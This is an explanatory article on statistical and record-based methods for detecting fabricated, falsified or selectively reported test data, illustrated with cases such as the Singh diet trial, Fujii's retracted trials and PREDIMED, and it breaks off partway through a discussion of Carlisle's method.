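# Detecting Fabricated or Manipulated Test Data, and What It Means for AI Evaluation Records

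## What counts as fabricated test data and what evidence it leaves

Fabricated test data are results that someone reports for tests nobody ran. Related kinds of bad data include real results that someone altered or selectively submitted. The problem is most serious when the party running the test has a stake in the result, which is very common. Drug makers test their own tablets before sale, factories measure their own emissions, scientists report their own trials, and AI developers run many of the safety tests on their own models. The regulator, journal editor or judge usually receives a document and has to decide whether to believe it.

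Outsiders can check such a document because most fakers don't know enough to make a convincing fake. *Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) points out that to avoid detection, a forger has to know how the thing under study normally behaves and how much random scatter a sample of that size should show. Forgers tend to get the scatter wrong. They also leave non-statistical traces in files, logs and leftover samples.

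### Four routes to the same wrong result

Suppose a laboratory is testing a batch of tablets that should each contain 100 mg of a drug. The analyst measures ten tablets, and the batch passes if they average between 95 and 105 mg. An honest test of the ten tablets gives an average of 93.8 mg, so the batch should fail, but the certificate can still show a pass.

**Fabrication** is reporting results from tests or measurements that nobody performed. For example, an analyst may skip the test and type in ten numbers that average 99.

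A tester may run the test, dislike the results, and change three low readings of 88, 89 and 90 to 98, 97 and 99, raising the average to 96.5. This is **falsification**, which means altering, swapping or deleting real results so that the report misstates what the test found.

Or she may test three sets of ten tablets, get averages of 93.8, 94.4 and 95.6, and send in only the last. Running several real tests and reporting only the favourable ones is called **selective reporting**. Every number on the certificate is genuine, so the certificate alone gives a checker almost no evidence of the missing results.

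Finally, the wrong result may be an **honest error**. The reference solution the analyst uses to calibrate her instrument is 4% weaker than its label, so every reading comes out too high, and the same ten tablets average about 97.7. The patient still gets the same weak tablets as in the other three cases.

The official definitions draw the lines slightly differently. The Office of Research Integrity in the US health department (ORI, 2025) applies a rule on misconduct in federally supported health research, which covers allegations that institutions receive from January 2026 onwards. The rule defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Its definition of falsification includes omitting data so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately. If the tablet test had been federally supported health research, the analyst who buried two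 failing sets could therefore have been guilty of falsification. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025), a review of statistical methods in psychology, instead classes exploiting flexible analysis choices to reach a wanted result ("p-hacking") as a questionable practice, distinct from inventing data. Even if the law treats selective reporting as falsification, keeping the two separate is useful for detecting bad data because they leave different traces.

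### What a test record is made of

A certificate that reads "pass, average 96.5 mg" summarizes more detailed records. How much a checker can find out depends mostly on how far into those records the laboratory lets her look.

| Layer | In the tablet example | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample or subject | The tablets | Test leftover tablets again |
| Raw data | Ten readings, one per tablet | Look for repeated or impossible values, and for too much or too little scatter |
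| Summary data | The average and the spread | Check the arithmetic; compare with other batches |
| Report | The certificate | Compare it with the other layers |
| Metadata | Time, analyst and instrument for each reading | Ask whether the work could have happened when and where the laboratory claims |
| Audit trail | The system's automatic log of who created, changed or deleted each reading, and when | Find runs that the report leaves out, and readings that changed afterwards |

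Metadata is the least familiar of these to most people. The usual example is from *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), guidance that explains the US Food and Drug Administration's record-keeping requirements to drug makers. The number "23" is meaningless without a unit such as "mg", which is metadata. So are the time of the test, who ran it, and which instrument they used. The agency expects firms to keep all of this attached to the reading so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened.

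The format of a record also affects what a checker can see. FDA distinguishes static records, such as a paper printout or an image, from dynamic ones that a user can still work on. Drug laboratories rely heavily on chromatography, which separates a mixture and draws a peak for each ingredient. The size of the peak gives the amount. In a dynamic file, the analyst can make a peak look larger or smaller by moving the baseline under it. Sometimes there is a good reason to do this, but a checker who receives only the printout sees the final peak and can't tell whether it was the analyst's first attempt or her sixth. With the original file and its audit trail, the checker can see each reprocessing and should find a reason recorded for it. A firm that discards a result for a sound scientific reason must still keep it in the batch record, along with the investigation that justified discarding it.

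The four versions of the tablet story leave different patterns across the layers of records. The fabricated readings may look fine on the certificate and even in the table of raw data, but the instrument holds no files for them. With falsification, the table contains 98, 97 and 99, while the audit trail still contains 88, 89 and 90. Selective reporting can't be detected by inspecting the ten reported readings, but it can be detected by counting the thirty runs in the log. With the honest error, the records are consistent at every layer because the files exist, nobody changed anything, and there was one run. Only a fresh test of the leftover tablets, with a good reference solution, would expose it.

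### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence that test data are bad comes from patterns in the numbers, from the history of the record, or from a second measurement or copy.

Patterns in the numbers are the easiest evidence to look for, since the checker needs only what the tested party has already handed over. Crone and Green divide the statistical tools into those that need raw data and those that work on summary data such as averages and spreads. Summary data are far easier to get but far less informative. A skilled or lucky forger can still pass either kind of check. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes this problem in clinical trials, where invented patient records can be statistically plausible, with none of the oddities that would trigger an automated check.

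The history of the record means its metadata, audit trail and other signs of how and when it was created. This evidence is often more direct than a statistical pattern. For example, a log entry showing that a named user changed 88 to 98 at ten past six needs very little interpretation. But the tested party normally owns the computer, so the evidence is only as reliable as the controls that stop people from switching off or editing the log.

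A second measurement or copy provides a check that doesn't rely on the original record alone. An investigator can retest leftover tablets, repeat the experiment, or compare the database line by line with another version of it. This is the best way to check whether a number is right, but it is expensive and depends on a sample or copy having survived. A mismatch between two measurements also doesn't by itself show which one is wrong or why.

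### How a statistical test for bad data works

Tests of numerical patterns differ in their details but follow the same steps. The checker states what honest data should look like, measures how far the submitted data depart from that, and then considers the innocent causes that could have produced the departure. The expected pattern may come from theory (Benford's law, for instance, predicts how often each leading digit appears in many natural datasets) or from reference data, which the checker knows or believes to be genuine.

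Simonsohn applied all of these steps to a 2011 psychology paper by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues. In one of its experiments, people went up to a theatre stage, went down to the orchestra pit, or stayed level, and then poured hot sauce for a stranger to taste. The researchers predicted that people higher up would be kinder and pour less. The three group averages differed widely, from about 40 to 86 grams. The standard deviations, which measure how much individuals within a group vary, were 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. With only fifteen people in each group, standard deviations should differ far more than that.

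To estimate how often chance would produce standard deviations this similar, he simulated the experiment 100,000 times by random sampling. He assumed that the true spread was identical in all three groups, the assumption most favourable to the authors. Only 1.3% of the simulated experiments gave standard deviations as similar as the real ones, which is only suggestive. When he combined the paper's three experiments, 15 in 100,000 simulated papers showed as much similarity as the real one.

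He then checked for innocent explanations. Other researchers using similar tasks had reported much more varied figures, which was evidence against the measures themselves keeping the spread constant. He had run the test only because the numbers struck him as odd, so the result could have been a fluke. He therefore looked at other papers by the same authors and found the same excessive similarity. He also asked for the raw data to check for a reporting error or an unusually shaped distribution. He found no reporting error, and the result barely changed when he reran the simulation by drawing from the actual observations.

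An innocent explanation also has to account for the direction of the anomaly. In a second case, the group averages of quiz scores were too similar. The psychologist Dirk Smeesters told investigators that he might have miscoded two of the questions. Simonsohn replied that marking a quiz with the wrong answer key adds noise, which should have made the averages less similar.

The 1.3% and the 15 in 100,000 are both **p-values**. The American Statistical Association's position paper, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Tests for bad data often reverse the usual sense of "extreme" by treating results that are too regular as suspicious. For example, a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so ten straight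 heads cast serious doubt on whether the coin is fair.

That figure is a p-value, the probability of the data if the innocent model is true. It is not the probability that the innocent model is true given the data, so it does not mean there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the coin is fair. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a guide for American judges, collects examples of this common mistake from court opinions. It illustrates the difference with the US Senate. In 2024, 75 of the 100 senators were men, but the chance that a given man was a senator was practically zero.

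A **likelihood ratio** avoids part of this problem by comparing two explanations. It is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. According to the review *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), the vast majority of experts in forensic statistics regard it as the logically correct way to weigh evidence.

Suppose the ten tablet readings are unusually close together. (The figures here are invented.) In reference data from trusted laboratories, 1 genuine set in 100 is this tight, so the p-value is 0.01. Among sets known to be made up, 30 in 100 are this tight. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.01 = 30, so readings this tight are 30 times as probable if the analyst invented them as if she measured them. Now suppose this laboratory's instrument smooths its output, and 60 in 100 genuine sets from such instruments are this tight. The ratio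 becomes 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, and the same readings count mildly in the analyst's favour.

A likelihood ratio is only as good as the explanations someone thought to compare. Calculating a probability of guilt from it also requires the base rate, which is the share of all submissions that are bad.

People who check data can also mislead themselves by picking out results, much as a selective reporter misleads others. Kaye and Stern note that almost any large dataset contains some strange pattern, even a page of random digits. If an investigator runs forty tests and reports only the one that suggests a problem, nobody can interpret its p-value.

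### Why an anomaly does not show intent

Unevenly spread last digits do not prove that data were falsified. A balance that displays only even final digits, for example, will produce them even when the person using it is honest. The Embassy of Good Science's *Forensic Statistics to detect Data Fabrication*, a page on a research-ethics wiki, wrongly states that if the last digits in a dataset are not evenly spread, "the numbers are falsified".

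Even showing that chance did not produce a pattern can be difficult. Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, studied the table that compares patient groups at the start of a trial. Characteristics such as weight and blood pressure tend to be correlated, so one accident of sampling can show up in several rows, and a checker who treats the rows as independent will overstate the evidence against chance. They concluded that inconsistency with chance is extremely difficult to prove without information on those correlations. They offer their diagnostic as a trigger for further investigation.

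Evidence that rules out chance may not show who was responsible. Kaye and Stern describe a casino that sued its insurer over thefts it blamed on particular employees. Over eighteen months, its craps tables had kept 6% of the money wagered instead of the expected 20%. The court accepted that the gap was far too large for luck, but not that the suspected employees had caused it. The casino might have been skimming its own takings, other dealers might have been colluding with players, or professional cheats might have been at the tables. In a laboratory, the cause might be a faulty instrument, a clerk who pasted a column twice, or a supervisor who changed the readings after the analyst went home.

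Findings of misconduct usually depend on intent. Under the ORI rule, the institution has to show that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the conduct departed significantly from accepted practice. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk. A supervisor would probably be reckless if they knew a technician had invented readings before and signed the next set without looking. The standard of proof is that misconduct is more likely than not. A p-value can't show someone's state of mind, so evidence of that typically comes from logs, drafts, emails and interviews. ORI also treats missing data as evidence of misconduct if someone deliberately destroyed them after learning of the allegation, or claims to have them and refuses to hand them over.

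Crone and Green want a much higher bar for accusers and advise against alleging fraud without "incontrovertible evidence". This is sensible for public accusations, but requiring such evidence before asking questions would be self-defeating, because the decisive evidence is generally in files that nobody opens until someone voices a suspicion. Simonsohn took a reasonable middle course by sending his calculations to the authors and asking to see the raw data.

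## Digit tests and a suspect trial of diet and heart disease

In 1995 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, obtained the raw data behind a trial that its referees distrusted. The trial tested a diet rich in fruit and vegetables on 831 patients who had heart disease or risk factors for it. The referees had noticed that some p-values in the manuscript didn't follow from the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes given with them. The first author supplied the patients' measurements on handwritten sheets. Al-Marzouki, Evans and colleagues typed these measurements into a computer, tested them, and reported the results in *Are these data real?* (2005).

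The trial's investigators said they had randomly allocated 415 patients to the new diet and 416 to their usual food. Al-Marzouki and colleagues looked only at the baseline measurements, taken before treatment, because an effective treatment would make the groups differ afterwards. For reference data they used a Medical Research Council trial of a drug for mild high blood pressure, which nobody had questioned. They took 838 patients from five of its centres, picked at random. The five measurements common to both trials were height, weight, cholesterol, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure.

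### Two groups that should have matched

If investigators really allocate patients at random, the groups can differ at baseline only by chance. This applies to the averages, the scatter around them, and even habits of measurement such as rounding. About one comparison in twenty should fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The diet trial had 22 baseline measurements, so a checker would expect about one such difference in the averages and about one in the variances (standard deviations squared).

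In the diet trial, the variances differed for 16 of the 22 measurements and the averages for 10. In the drug trial, none of the five variances or five averages differed.

Height is the easiest case to picture. The two diet-trial groups had almost the same average height, 165.1 and 165.3 cm, but the standard deviation was 6.9 cm in one group and 3.9 cm in the other. The p-value for that gap is about 10⁻¹⁶. The corresponding figures in the drug trial were 9.2 and 9.1 cm. (The sheets didn't list heights, so the team worked them out from weight and body mass index.)

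Proschan and Shaw's warning about correlated rows applies to the count of 16, since fibre and soluble fibre, for example, rise and fall together. But correlation between rows can't explain a single comparison as extreme as the one for height.

### Last digits

The last digit of a precise measurement should be close to random. If a man weighs 67.3 kg, the 6 reflects his build, but drinking a few mouthfuls of water would change the 3 to a 4. In a large group whose weights range over tens of kilograms, all ten final digits should therefore appear about equally often. This works only if the measurement is precise enough. Hartgerink (2020), in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, simulated 100,000 values from a bell curve and found that the first and second digits were clearly uneven, while the third was nearly even.

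The usual check is a **chi-square test**. For each digit, the checker takes the difference between the actual and the expected count, squares it, and divides by the expected count. She then adds up the ten results. Here are the final digits of 100 invented blood pressure readings, where the expected count is 10 for each digit:

| Final digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
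| Count | 22 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 19 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The zeros contribute (22 − 10)²/10 = 14.4, the fives contribute 8.1, and the other eight digits contribute 7.1 between them, which makes 29.6. Random digits would give a total of about 9 on average, and would reach 29.6 only about once in 2,000 samples. So these digits are not random, but the likeliest reason is a nurse who often rounds to the nearest 5 or 10. (Hartgerink gives 50 readings as a rough minimum for the test.)

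Honest rounding can produce very large chi-square values. In the drug trial, the final digits of height gave values of 239 and 251 in the two groups, with p-values below 10⁻⁴⁵, but nobody thinks the staff invented the heights. Blood pressure in the same trial showed no digit preference, because the staff used a device designed to prevent it.

In the diet trial, the digits were unevenly distributed in every measurement that could be tested. This included cholesterol, where unevenness is odd because laboratory results aren't normally estimated by eye. It could still have an innocent cause, because the most common cholesterol value in both groups was 5.43 mmol/l, which equals 210 mg/dl. Someone may have converted round numbers from mg/dl to mmol/l.

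Al-Marzouki and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the digits of the two groups. If the same staff measure everyone without knowing who is in which group, they should round in the same way for both. In the drug trial, the groups' height digits did not differ significantly, despite all the rounding (chi-square 5, p = 0.83). In the diet trial, the groups' digits differed significantly for 14 of the 21 measurements that had final digits to compare. The paper's abstract gives this as 14 of 22, which counts height. Cholesterol was among the seven that did not differ, which fits with an innocent cause for its odd digits. The biggest differences were in fibre and carbohydrates, with p-values below 10⁻²³.

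### Ruling out innocent explanations

Tampering with the allocation, for example by steering sicker people into one group, could produce some of these patterns in data from real patients. But it would also have shifted the averages of things a doctor can see when recruiting a patient, such as weight and blood pressure, and those averages matched. It also wouldn't explain why heights varied much less in one group than in the other.

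Perhaps separate staff recorded the two groups, each with their own rounding habits. This could explain the digits, but it would contradict the claim that these staff didn't know which patients were on the diet. The different rounding habits would barely affect the averages and variances.

Perhaps the staff recorded the "baseline" diets after the new diet had begun, a possibility the paper does not discuss. That could explain why all ten averages that differed were for nutrients or vitamins. But in the published results the diet group was below the control group on fibre and vitamin C, when eating more fruit and vegetables should have raised both.

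Al-Marzouki and colleagues concluded that the data were "either fabricated or falsified". In her doctoral thesis, *A statistical investigation of fraud and misconduct in clinical trials*, Al-Marzouki also tested the order of the patients. Whether one patient is above or below the median should not predict whether the next patient on the list is, but for nearly every measurement in the diet trial, high values followed high ones and low values followed low ones. She suggested that different people had invented the two groups' data, which fits the evidence but is a guess. The case that these were not genuine measurements of randomly allocated patients is much stronger, because no single innocent cause seems to explain the several anomalies.

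### What became of the trial

The *BMJ* never published the manuscript. Its first author was Ram B Singh, a private practitioner in Uttar Pradesh, India, who had published a different paper in the journal in 1992. According to the timeline in White's *Suspected research fraud* (2005), the statistician Stephen Evans delivered his report on the raw data in 1999. Singh denied some of the allegations and did not answer fully.

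An editor would normally ask the researcher's employer to investigate, but Singh had no employer. The *BMJ*'s editor, Richard Smith, took the case to India's National Human Rights Commission, which passed it to the Indian Council of Medical Research. The council replied that it was difficult to judge the data without the raw data and more information on how Singh had done the research. In 2002 it said it had no power to act. Later that year *The Lancet* published another diet trial by Singh. When the *BMJ* told *The Lancet* about its concerns, the *Lancet*'s editor asked one of Singh's co-authors to investigate, and the co-author's report cleared Singh.

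The *BMJ* made its concerns public in July 2005, ten years after it received the sheets. Its *Expression of concern* (2005) was about Singh's 1992 paper, not the trial that Al-Marzouki and colleagues had analysed. *The Lancet* issued a similar notice about its own paper. *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Ana, Koehlmoos and colleagues, 2013), which Smith co-wrote, said it was still unresolved whether Singh was guilty or falsely accused. Singh has always denied misconduct, and was still publishing at that time.

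### Benford's law

Unlike last digits, first digits in many collections of numbers are much more often low than high. **Benford's law** gives the expected share of numbers that start with the digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2, and 4.6% for 9.

A savings account that earns 10% interest a year shows why. A balance of 100 takes about 7.3 years to reach 200, and its first digit is 1 the whole time. Going from 900 to 1,000 takes only 1.1 years. Growing from 100 to 1,000 takes about 24 years, so the balance starts with a 1 for 30% of that time. The same is true of any set of numbers that spreads smoothly over several powers of ten, because a number has to double to go from 1 to 2 but grow by only 11% to go from 9 to 10.

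Most scientific measurements don't spread widely enough for Benford's law. Hartgerink says the law requires a scale with a true zero, a range from about 1 to 1,000,000, no cut-offs, and no habit of rounding. In a psychology master's thesis, *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, Crone (2025) adds that the test needs at least 250 observations to have adequate power. The heights in the diet trial ran from 140 to 179 cm, so they all started with a 1, as did all the heights in the drug trial. Applying Benford's law to height would have flagged both trials as suspect.

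Even where the conditions hold, a test based on Benford's law may miss some fabricated data. Hartgerink cites experiments suggesting that people can invent numbers whose first digits roughly fit the law.

### GRIM and impossible averages

Some errors can be detected from a single published average. Suppose a paper reports that 20 people answered a question on a whole-number scale from 1 to 7, with an average of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 answers can average 3.47.

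This is the **GRIM test** (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised. It needs only the average, the sample size and the knowledge that the answers are whole numbers. It stops working at around 100 people per group, because at that size every average with two decimal places is possible. A related test, GRIMMER, checks standard deviations. The same arithmetic works for any score that is a count divided by a total, including the percentage of test questions that an AI model gets right.

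Failing the test means that the published figures can't all be right, but the mistake may be trivial. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the other 19 answers could add up to 66, and 66/19 rounds to 3.47. The average would then be correct and the sample size wrong. A forger can also pass the test by inventing the individual answers and letting a computer average them, which always produces a possible average. GRIM therefore mainly detects averages that were made up or mistyped directly.

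### How the tests perform on known fakes

It is hard to judge how well these methods work without data known to be fabricated. For *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues (2019) asked researchers to fabricate data. They then tested which methods could distinguish the fabricated data from results that large, collaborative psychology projects had collected for the same experiments.

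Their first study used 36 genuine and 39 fabricated sets of summary data on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Two methods did fairly well. One was Simonsohn's method, which looks for standard deviations that are too similar, as long as the checker allowed for real differences in spread between groups. The other looked for effects that were too big.

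A third method, which tests whether groups are suspiciously alike, did poorly. It adds up −2 × ln(1 − *p*) over a paper's p-values, so that values near 1 count heavily. (A p-value of 0.5 adds 1.4 to the total and one of 0.997 adds 11.6.) It is similar to the method that John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, applied to baseline tables. Hartgerink had shown that the third method worked on an invented example and on figures from a real fraud case, so its failure here is a good reason not to trust a method just because it has had a few striking successes.

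The second study used raw data from the Stroop task, in which people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. It compared 21 genuine datasets with 28 fabricated ones. Digit tests did no better than chance at telling them apart, while tests of variances, effect sizes and associations between variables ranged from fairly good to excellent. For example, people who respond slowly on average also tend to have more variable response times, and someone inventing the data may not know this or may find it too hard to imitate. The evidence was mixed on whether random number generators helped the forgers.

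These results fit the diet trial rather well, since the strongest evidence there also came from the variances. But people who forge data to advance their careers may take more care than people who invent it for an experiment, and they may also get lazy after years of success.

Crone therefore used real cases, comparing 70 psychology papers retracted for fabrication or falsification with 366 controls, which were similar papers mostly from the same journals and years. Effect sizes separated the two sets best. Cohen's *d*, the usual measure of effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Its median was 0.95 in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the controls. Crone had enough data to compare 36 retracted papers individually with their own controls, and 19 of the 36 had significantly larger effects.

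The other tools were useless or worse:

| Check | Retracted papers | Control papers |
|---|---|---|
| Averages that passed GRIM | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Standard deviations that passed GRIMMER | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Papers with suspicious p-values overall | 0% | 3.1% |
| Individual p-values with a minor reporting error | 5.9% | 9.3% |

The comparison probably understates how well GRIM works, because papers seldom gave the size of each group and Crone had to estimate it from the total. The result for effect sizes may overstate their usefulness in detecting fabrication. Many of the retracted papers came from Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data for dozens of studies, and implausibly large effects were one of the signs that investigators used against him. Forgers who invent modest effects are less likely to get caught, so fewer of their papers appear in a sample of retractions.

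### Why Benford's law sometimes works

Crone cites several studies in medicine, biology and accounting which found that Benford's law separates fraudulent papers from honest ones. The accounting study, by Horton, Kumar and Wood (2020), examined the work of Professor James Hunton. According to Crone, researchers in these studies gather papers already known to contain fraudulent data, find comparable legitimate papers, and check how well the numbers in each set fit the law.

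This task is easier than the one in the Stroop experiment. Response times mostly fall between half a second and about a second, which is far too narrow a range for Benford's law, so genuine datasets would violate it too, whereas accounting figures are much more likely to range from single digits to millions. Pooling a set of papers also provides many more numbers than one small experiment. And with control papers for comparison, it matters less whether genuine data fit the law exactly, as long as the fraudulent papers fit it worse. Al-Marzouki and colleagues gained the same advantage by comparing the digits of one randomised group with those of the other. But an editor can't tell from a difference between two sets of papers how often the test would be wrong about a new manuscript.

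Digit patterns can be even more informative in very large datasets. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* describes a machine-learning program that used digit frequencies to distinguish genetic measurements from 100 real tumour samples and 50 fake ones with almost perfect accuracy. The researchers had made the fakes with three computer methods and trained the program on labelled examples of real and fake data. But someone checking a single suspicious dataset rarely has labelled fakes to learn from and doesn't know how the forger worked. Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues advise comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic, and oppose running such tools automatically across the literature.

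## Baseline tables and raw data in clinical trials submitted to journals

Looking for suspiciously similar groups worked poorly in Hartgerink's experiment, but it has had some successes in medicine. The anaesthetist John Carlisle developed the best-known version, and by 2019 variants of it had helped expose three of the six scientists with the most retractions in the world, according to Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials*. But when Carlisle audited trials submitted to his own journal, *Anaesthesia*, his method missed most of the bad ones, which he found by going through spreadsheets of individual patient data.

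### How alike random groups should be

Carlisle's method uses the baseline table. Random allocation makes the groups' averages similar but not identical. Suppose a trial randomly splits 200 patients into two groups of 100, and their weights have a standard deviation of 10 kg. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2/100), or about 1.4 kg. The averages will differ by more than 2.8 kg in about one trial in twenty, and by less than 90 grams equally often, so a checker should find either result equally surprising.

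Forgers often make the groups in a baseline table too alike. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* explains that they do this to get the table past the referees. Others make the groups too different, probably because they don't know what random data look like.

The method has four steps:

1. For each measurement, use the averages, standard deviations and group sizes to calculate a p-value for the difference between the groups. In the example, a difference of 2.8 kg has a p-value of 0.05 and one of 90 grams has a p-value of 0.95.
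2. Convert each p-value to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.95 becomes 1.645, and 0.05 becomes −1.645.
3. Add up the z-scores and divide by the square root of how many there are.
4. Convert the result back into a single p-value for the trial. A value near 1 means the groups are too alike, and a value near 0 means they are too different.

Suppose a table has ten measurements, each with a p-value of 0.95. None is remarkable alone, but their z-scores add up to 16.45, and dividing by √10 gives a combined z-score of 5.2. A score that high would occur by chance in about one honest trial in ten million.

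This calculation assumes that the ten results are independent, but the rows of a baseline table are often correlated. If every pair of z-scores has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their sum is 10 + (10 × 9 × 0.5) = 55 instead of 10. Dividing 16.45 by √55 gives only 2.2, and chance would produce a value at least that high in about one honest trial in 75. The baseline table doesn't show which of the two answers is more accurate.

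A correlation of 0.5 between these z-scores is quite high. The z-scores reflect how close the groups are, regardless of which has the higher value, so the measurements themselves would need a correlation of at least 0.7. Weaker correlations also increase false positives. Proschan and Shaw studied a similar test that should flag 5% of trials with genuine data. It flagged 15% with ten measurements correlated at 0.5, and 54% with a hundred.

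### Yoshitaka Fujii

The method became known through the case of Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist who published many trials of drugs to prevent nausea after surgery. In 2000 Peter Kranke and two colleagues wrote to the journal *Anesthesia & Analgesia* that his data were "incredibly nice". *Retraction of articles written by Dr. Yoshitaka Fujii* (Miller, 2012) reports that they had seen 13 papers in which exactly the same share of patients had headaches in every group, and eight others in which the groups differed by no more than one patient. The journal printed the letter with a reply from Fujii, and then published 11 more of his papers, according to Nautilus' *How the Biggest Fabricator in Science Got Caught*.

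A decade later Carlisle complained to *Anaesthesia* that Fujii's work was still distorting the evidence, and the editor challenged him to analyse it. Carlisle, who had no special training in statistics, published his analysis of 168 trials in 2012. For 28 of the 33 variables he examined, he estimated that the probability of the published pattern ranged from 1 in 25 to less than 1 in 10³³.

One of the trials compared three doses of a sedative in 24 dogs. The average pressure in the right atrium of the heart was 5 in all three groups, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. Proschan and Shaw compared two of the groups on eight measurements by squaring the z-scores for the differences and adding them up. With genuine data the sum would average 8, but here it was 0.26. If the measurements were independent, the chance of a sum this low would be about 1 in 100,000. With a correlation of 0.9 between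 every pair, which they consider unrealistically high, it would still be about 1 in 180.

The full case against Fujii was much stronger than the evidence from any one table. Carlisle examined each variable across many trials, and separate trials should have separate patients, so a coincidence in one can't affect another. His original formula exaggerated the evidence. A corrected analysis in 2015 cut the number of trials with p-values below 0.01 from 86 to 60, but the overall pattern was still far beyond what chance would produce.

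Investigators then looked for the records behind the trials. One hospital found no documentation for any of the 49 articles Fujii had written while he was there. *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers* (Dyer, 2012) reports that the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists examined notebooks, interviewed Fujii and his co-authors, and concluded that he had faked 172 papers. Journals eventually retracted 183, which was the record until the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt overtook him. Retraction Watch's *Now, 240* counts 240 retractions for Boldt.

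Prolific fakers are an important part of the problem. *Top-cited scientists linked to quarter of retracted RCTs* (Chipman, 2026) reports that six researchers account for 22% of 1,300 retracted randomised trials, and that three of the six worked in anaesthesiology. Carlisle's method suits such cases because a checker can pool the evidence from many trials. If someone fakes only one trial, the checker has far less evidence.

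### Screening 5,087 published trials

In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle screened 5,087 trials published between 2000 and 2015 in six anaesthesia journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The combined p-value was within 0.05 of 0 or 1 for 15.2% of the 5,015 unretracted trials and 43% of the 72 retracted trials. Chance would produce 10%.

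A much stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000, which chance alone would lead perhaps one honest trial in the sample to cross, flagged 90 trials. Journals had already retracted eight of these, seven of them by Fujii. (Retraction Watch counted differently. It listed 98 flagged papers, later corrected to 95, and said that 16 of the 98 were already retracted.)

The threshold therefore missed 64 of the 72 retracted trials. Journals probably retracted some of those for reasons that don't show in a baseline table, such as inadequate ethics approval. Still, the threshold caught only one retracted trial that wasn't Fujii's. The statistics alone couldn't show how many of the 82 flagged but unretracted trials were bad, because that also depends on the base rate of bad trials.

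Of 934 trials in the *New England Journal*, 11 were flagged. CBS News reported that the journal contacted each trial's researchers and resolved ten of the cases within a week. It eventually corrected five papers and retracted and replaced a sixth, PREDIMED, the most influential trial of the Mediterranean diet.

PREDIMED assigned more than 7,400 people in Spain to a Mediterranean diet or a low-fat diet. The 2013 paper reported about 30% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the Mediterranean diet. Its baseline p-value was below 10⁻²¹. After seeing Carlisle's analysis, the lead author audited the trial and found that couples who joined together had received the same diet. The investigator at one of the 11 sites had also put a whole village on the same diet without telling the other investigators. KAZU's *Errors Trigger Retraction Of Study On Mediterranean Diet's Heart Benefits*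 (2018) reports that this affected about 14% of participants. Bastian (2018), in *A Mediterranean diet trial's retraction and republication leaves a trail of questions*, gives 21%, which includes people at a site that used its randomisation tables inconsistently.

The reanalysis gave similar results, but the new paper no longer claimed that the diet had caused the benefits. Carlisle's method had correctly detected that the allocation wasn't random. There was no suggestion of fraud, although the p-value was far smaller than for Fujii's dogs. In a trial with thousands of participants, even a modest flaw in the allocation can produce an extremely small p-value.

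By July 2019, Scientific American had counted at least ten retractions and six corrections among the 90 flagged papers in the eight journals. So two years later, most of the papers had been neither retracted nor publicly corrected.

### The critics

An editorial published with the 2017 screen said "miscreants" would get a tap on the shoulder. The editors of *Anesthesiology*, which had published 12 of the flagged papers, called Carlisle's article "ethically questionable" and said his method flagged honest trials and was not a valid way to detect fabrication. In 2019 they corrected one of the 12, which had systematically wrong p-values in two tables. Its authors had lost the original data.

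Rounding, like correlation, can make an honest trial look suspicious. With Fujii's dogs, for example, if two groups of eight have a standard deviation of 2 and the researchers round averages to whole numbers, the printed averages will match in over a third of honest trials. Proschan and Shaw's calculation treats these matches as exact, so it overstates the evidence somewhat. Carlisle deals with rounding through simulation. He calculates each p-value in two or three ways and keeps the one closest to 0.5, which favours the authors.

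Authors also confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. In a group of 100 people, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. Labelling standard errors as standard deviations therefore makes an ordinary difference between groups of that size look ten times as large relative to the scatter. The opposite mistake makes the groups look far too alike.

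Yes/no characteristics, such as sex, cause a different problem. If a trial randomly splits 20 women and 20 men into two groups of 20, each group will get exactly 10 women about a quarter of the time. A naive test gives that result a p-value of 1, which corresponds to an infinite z-score. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle’s method for dichotomous variables* (2022) found that applying the method this way produces p-values that are wrong by orders of magnitude.

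Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, estimated how much some of these problems matter. They took 568 trials from all areas of medicine that PubMed, a database of medical papers, had indexed in February 2022. The method gave 26.2% of them extreme p-values. Mix-ups between standard errors and standard deviations could explain some of these, and allowing for them reduced the share to 20.6%. In a separate analysis they assumed various correlations between the measurements:

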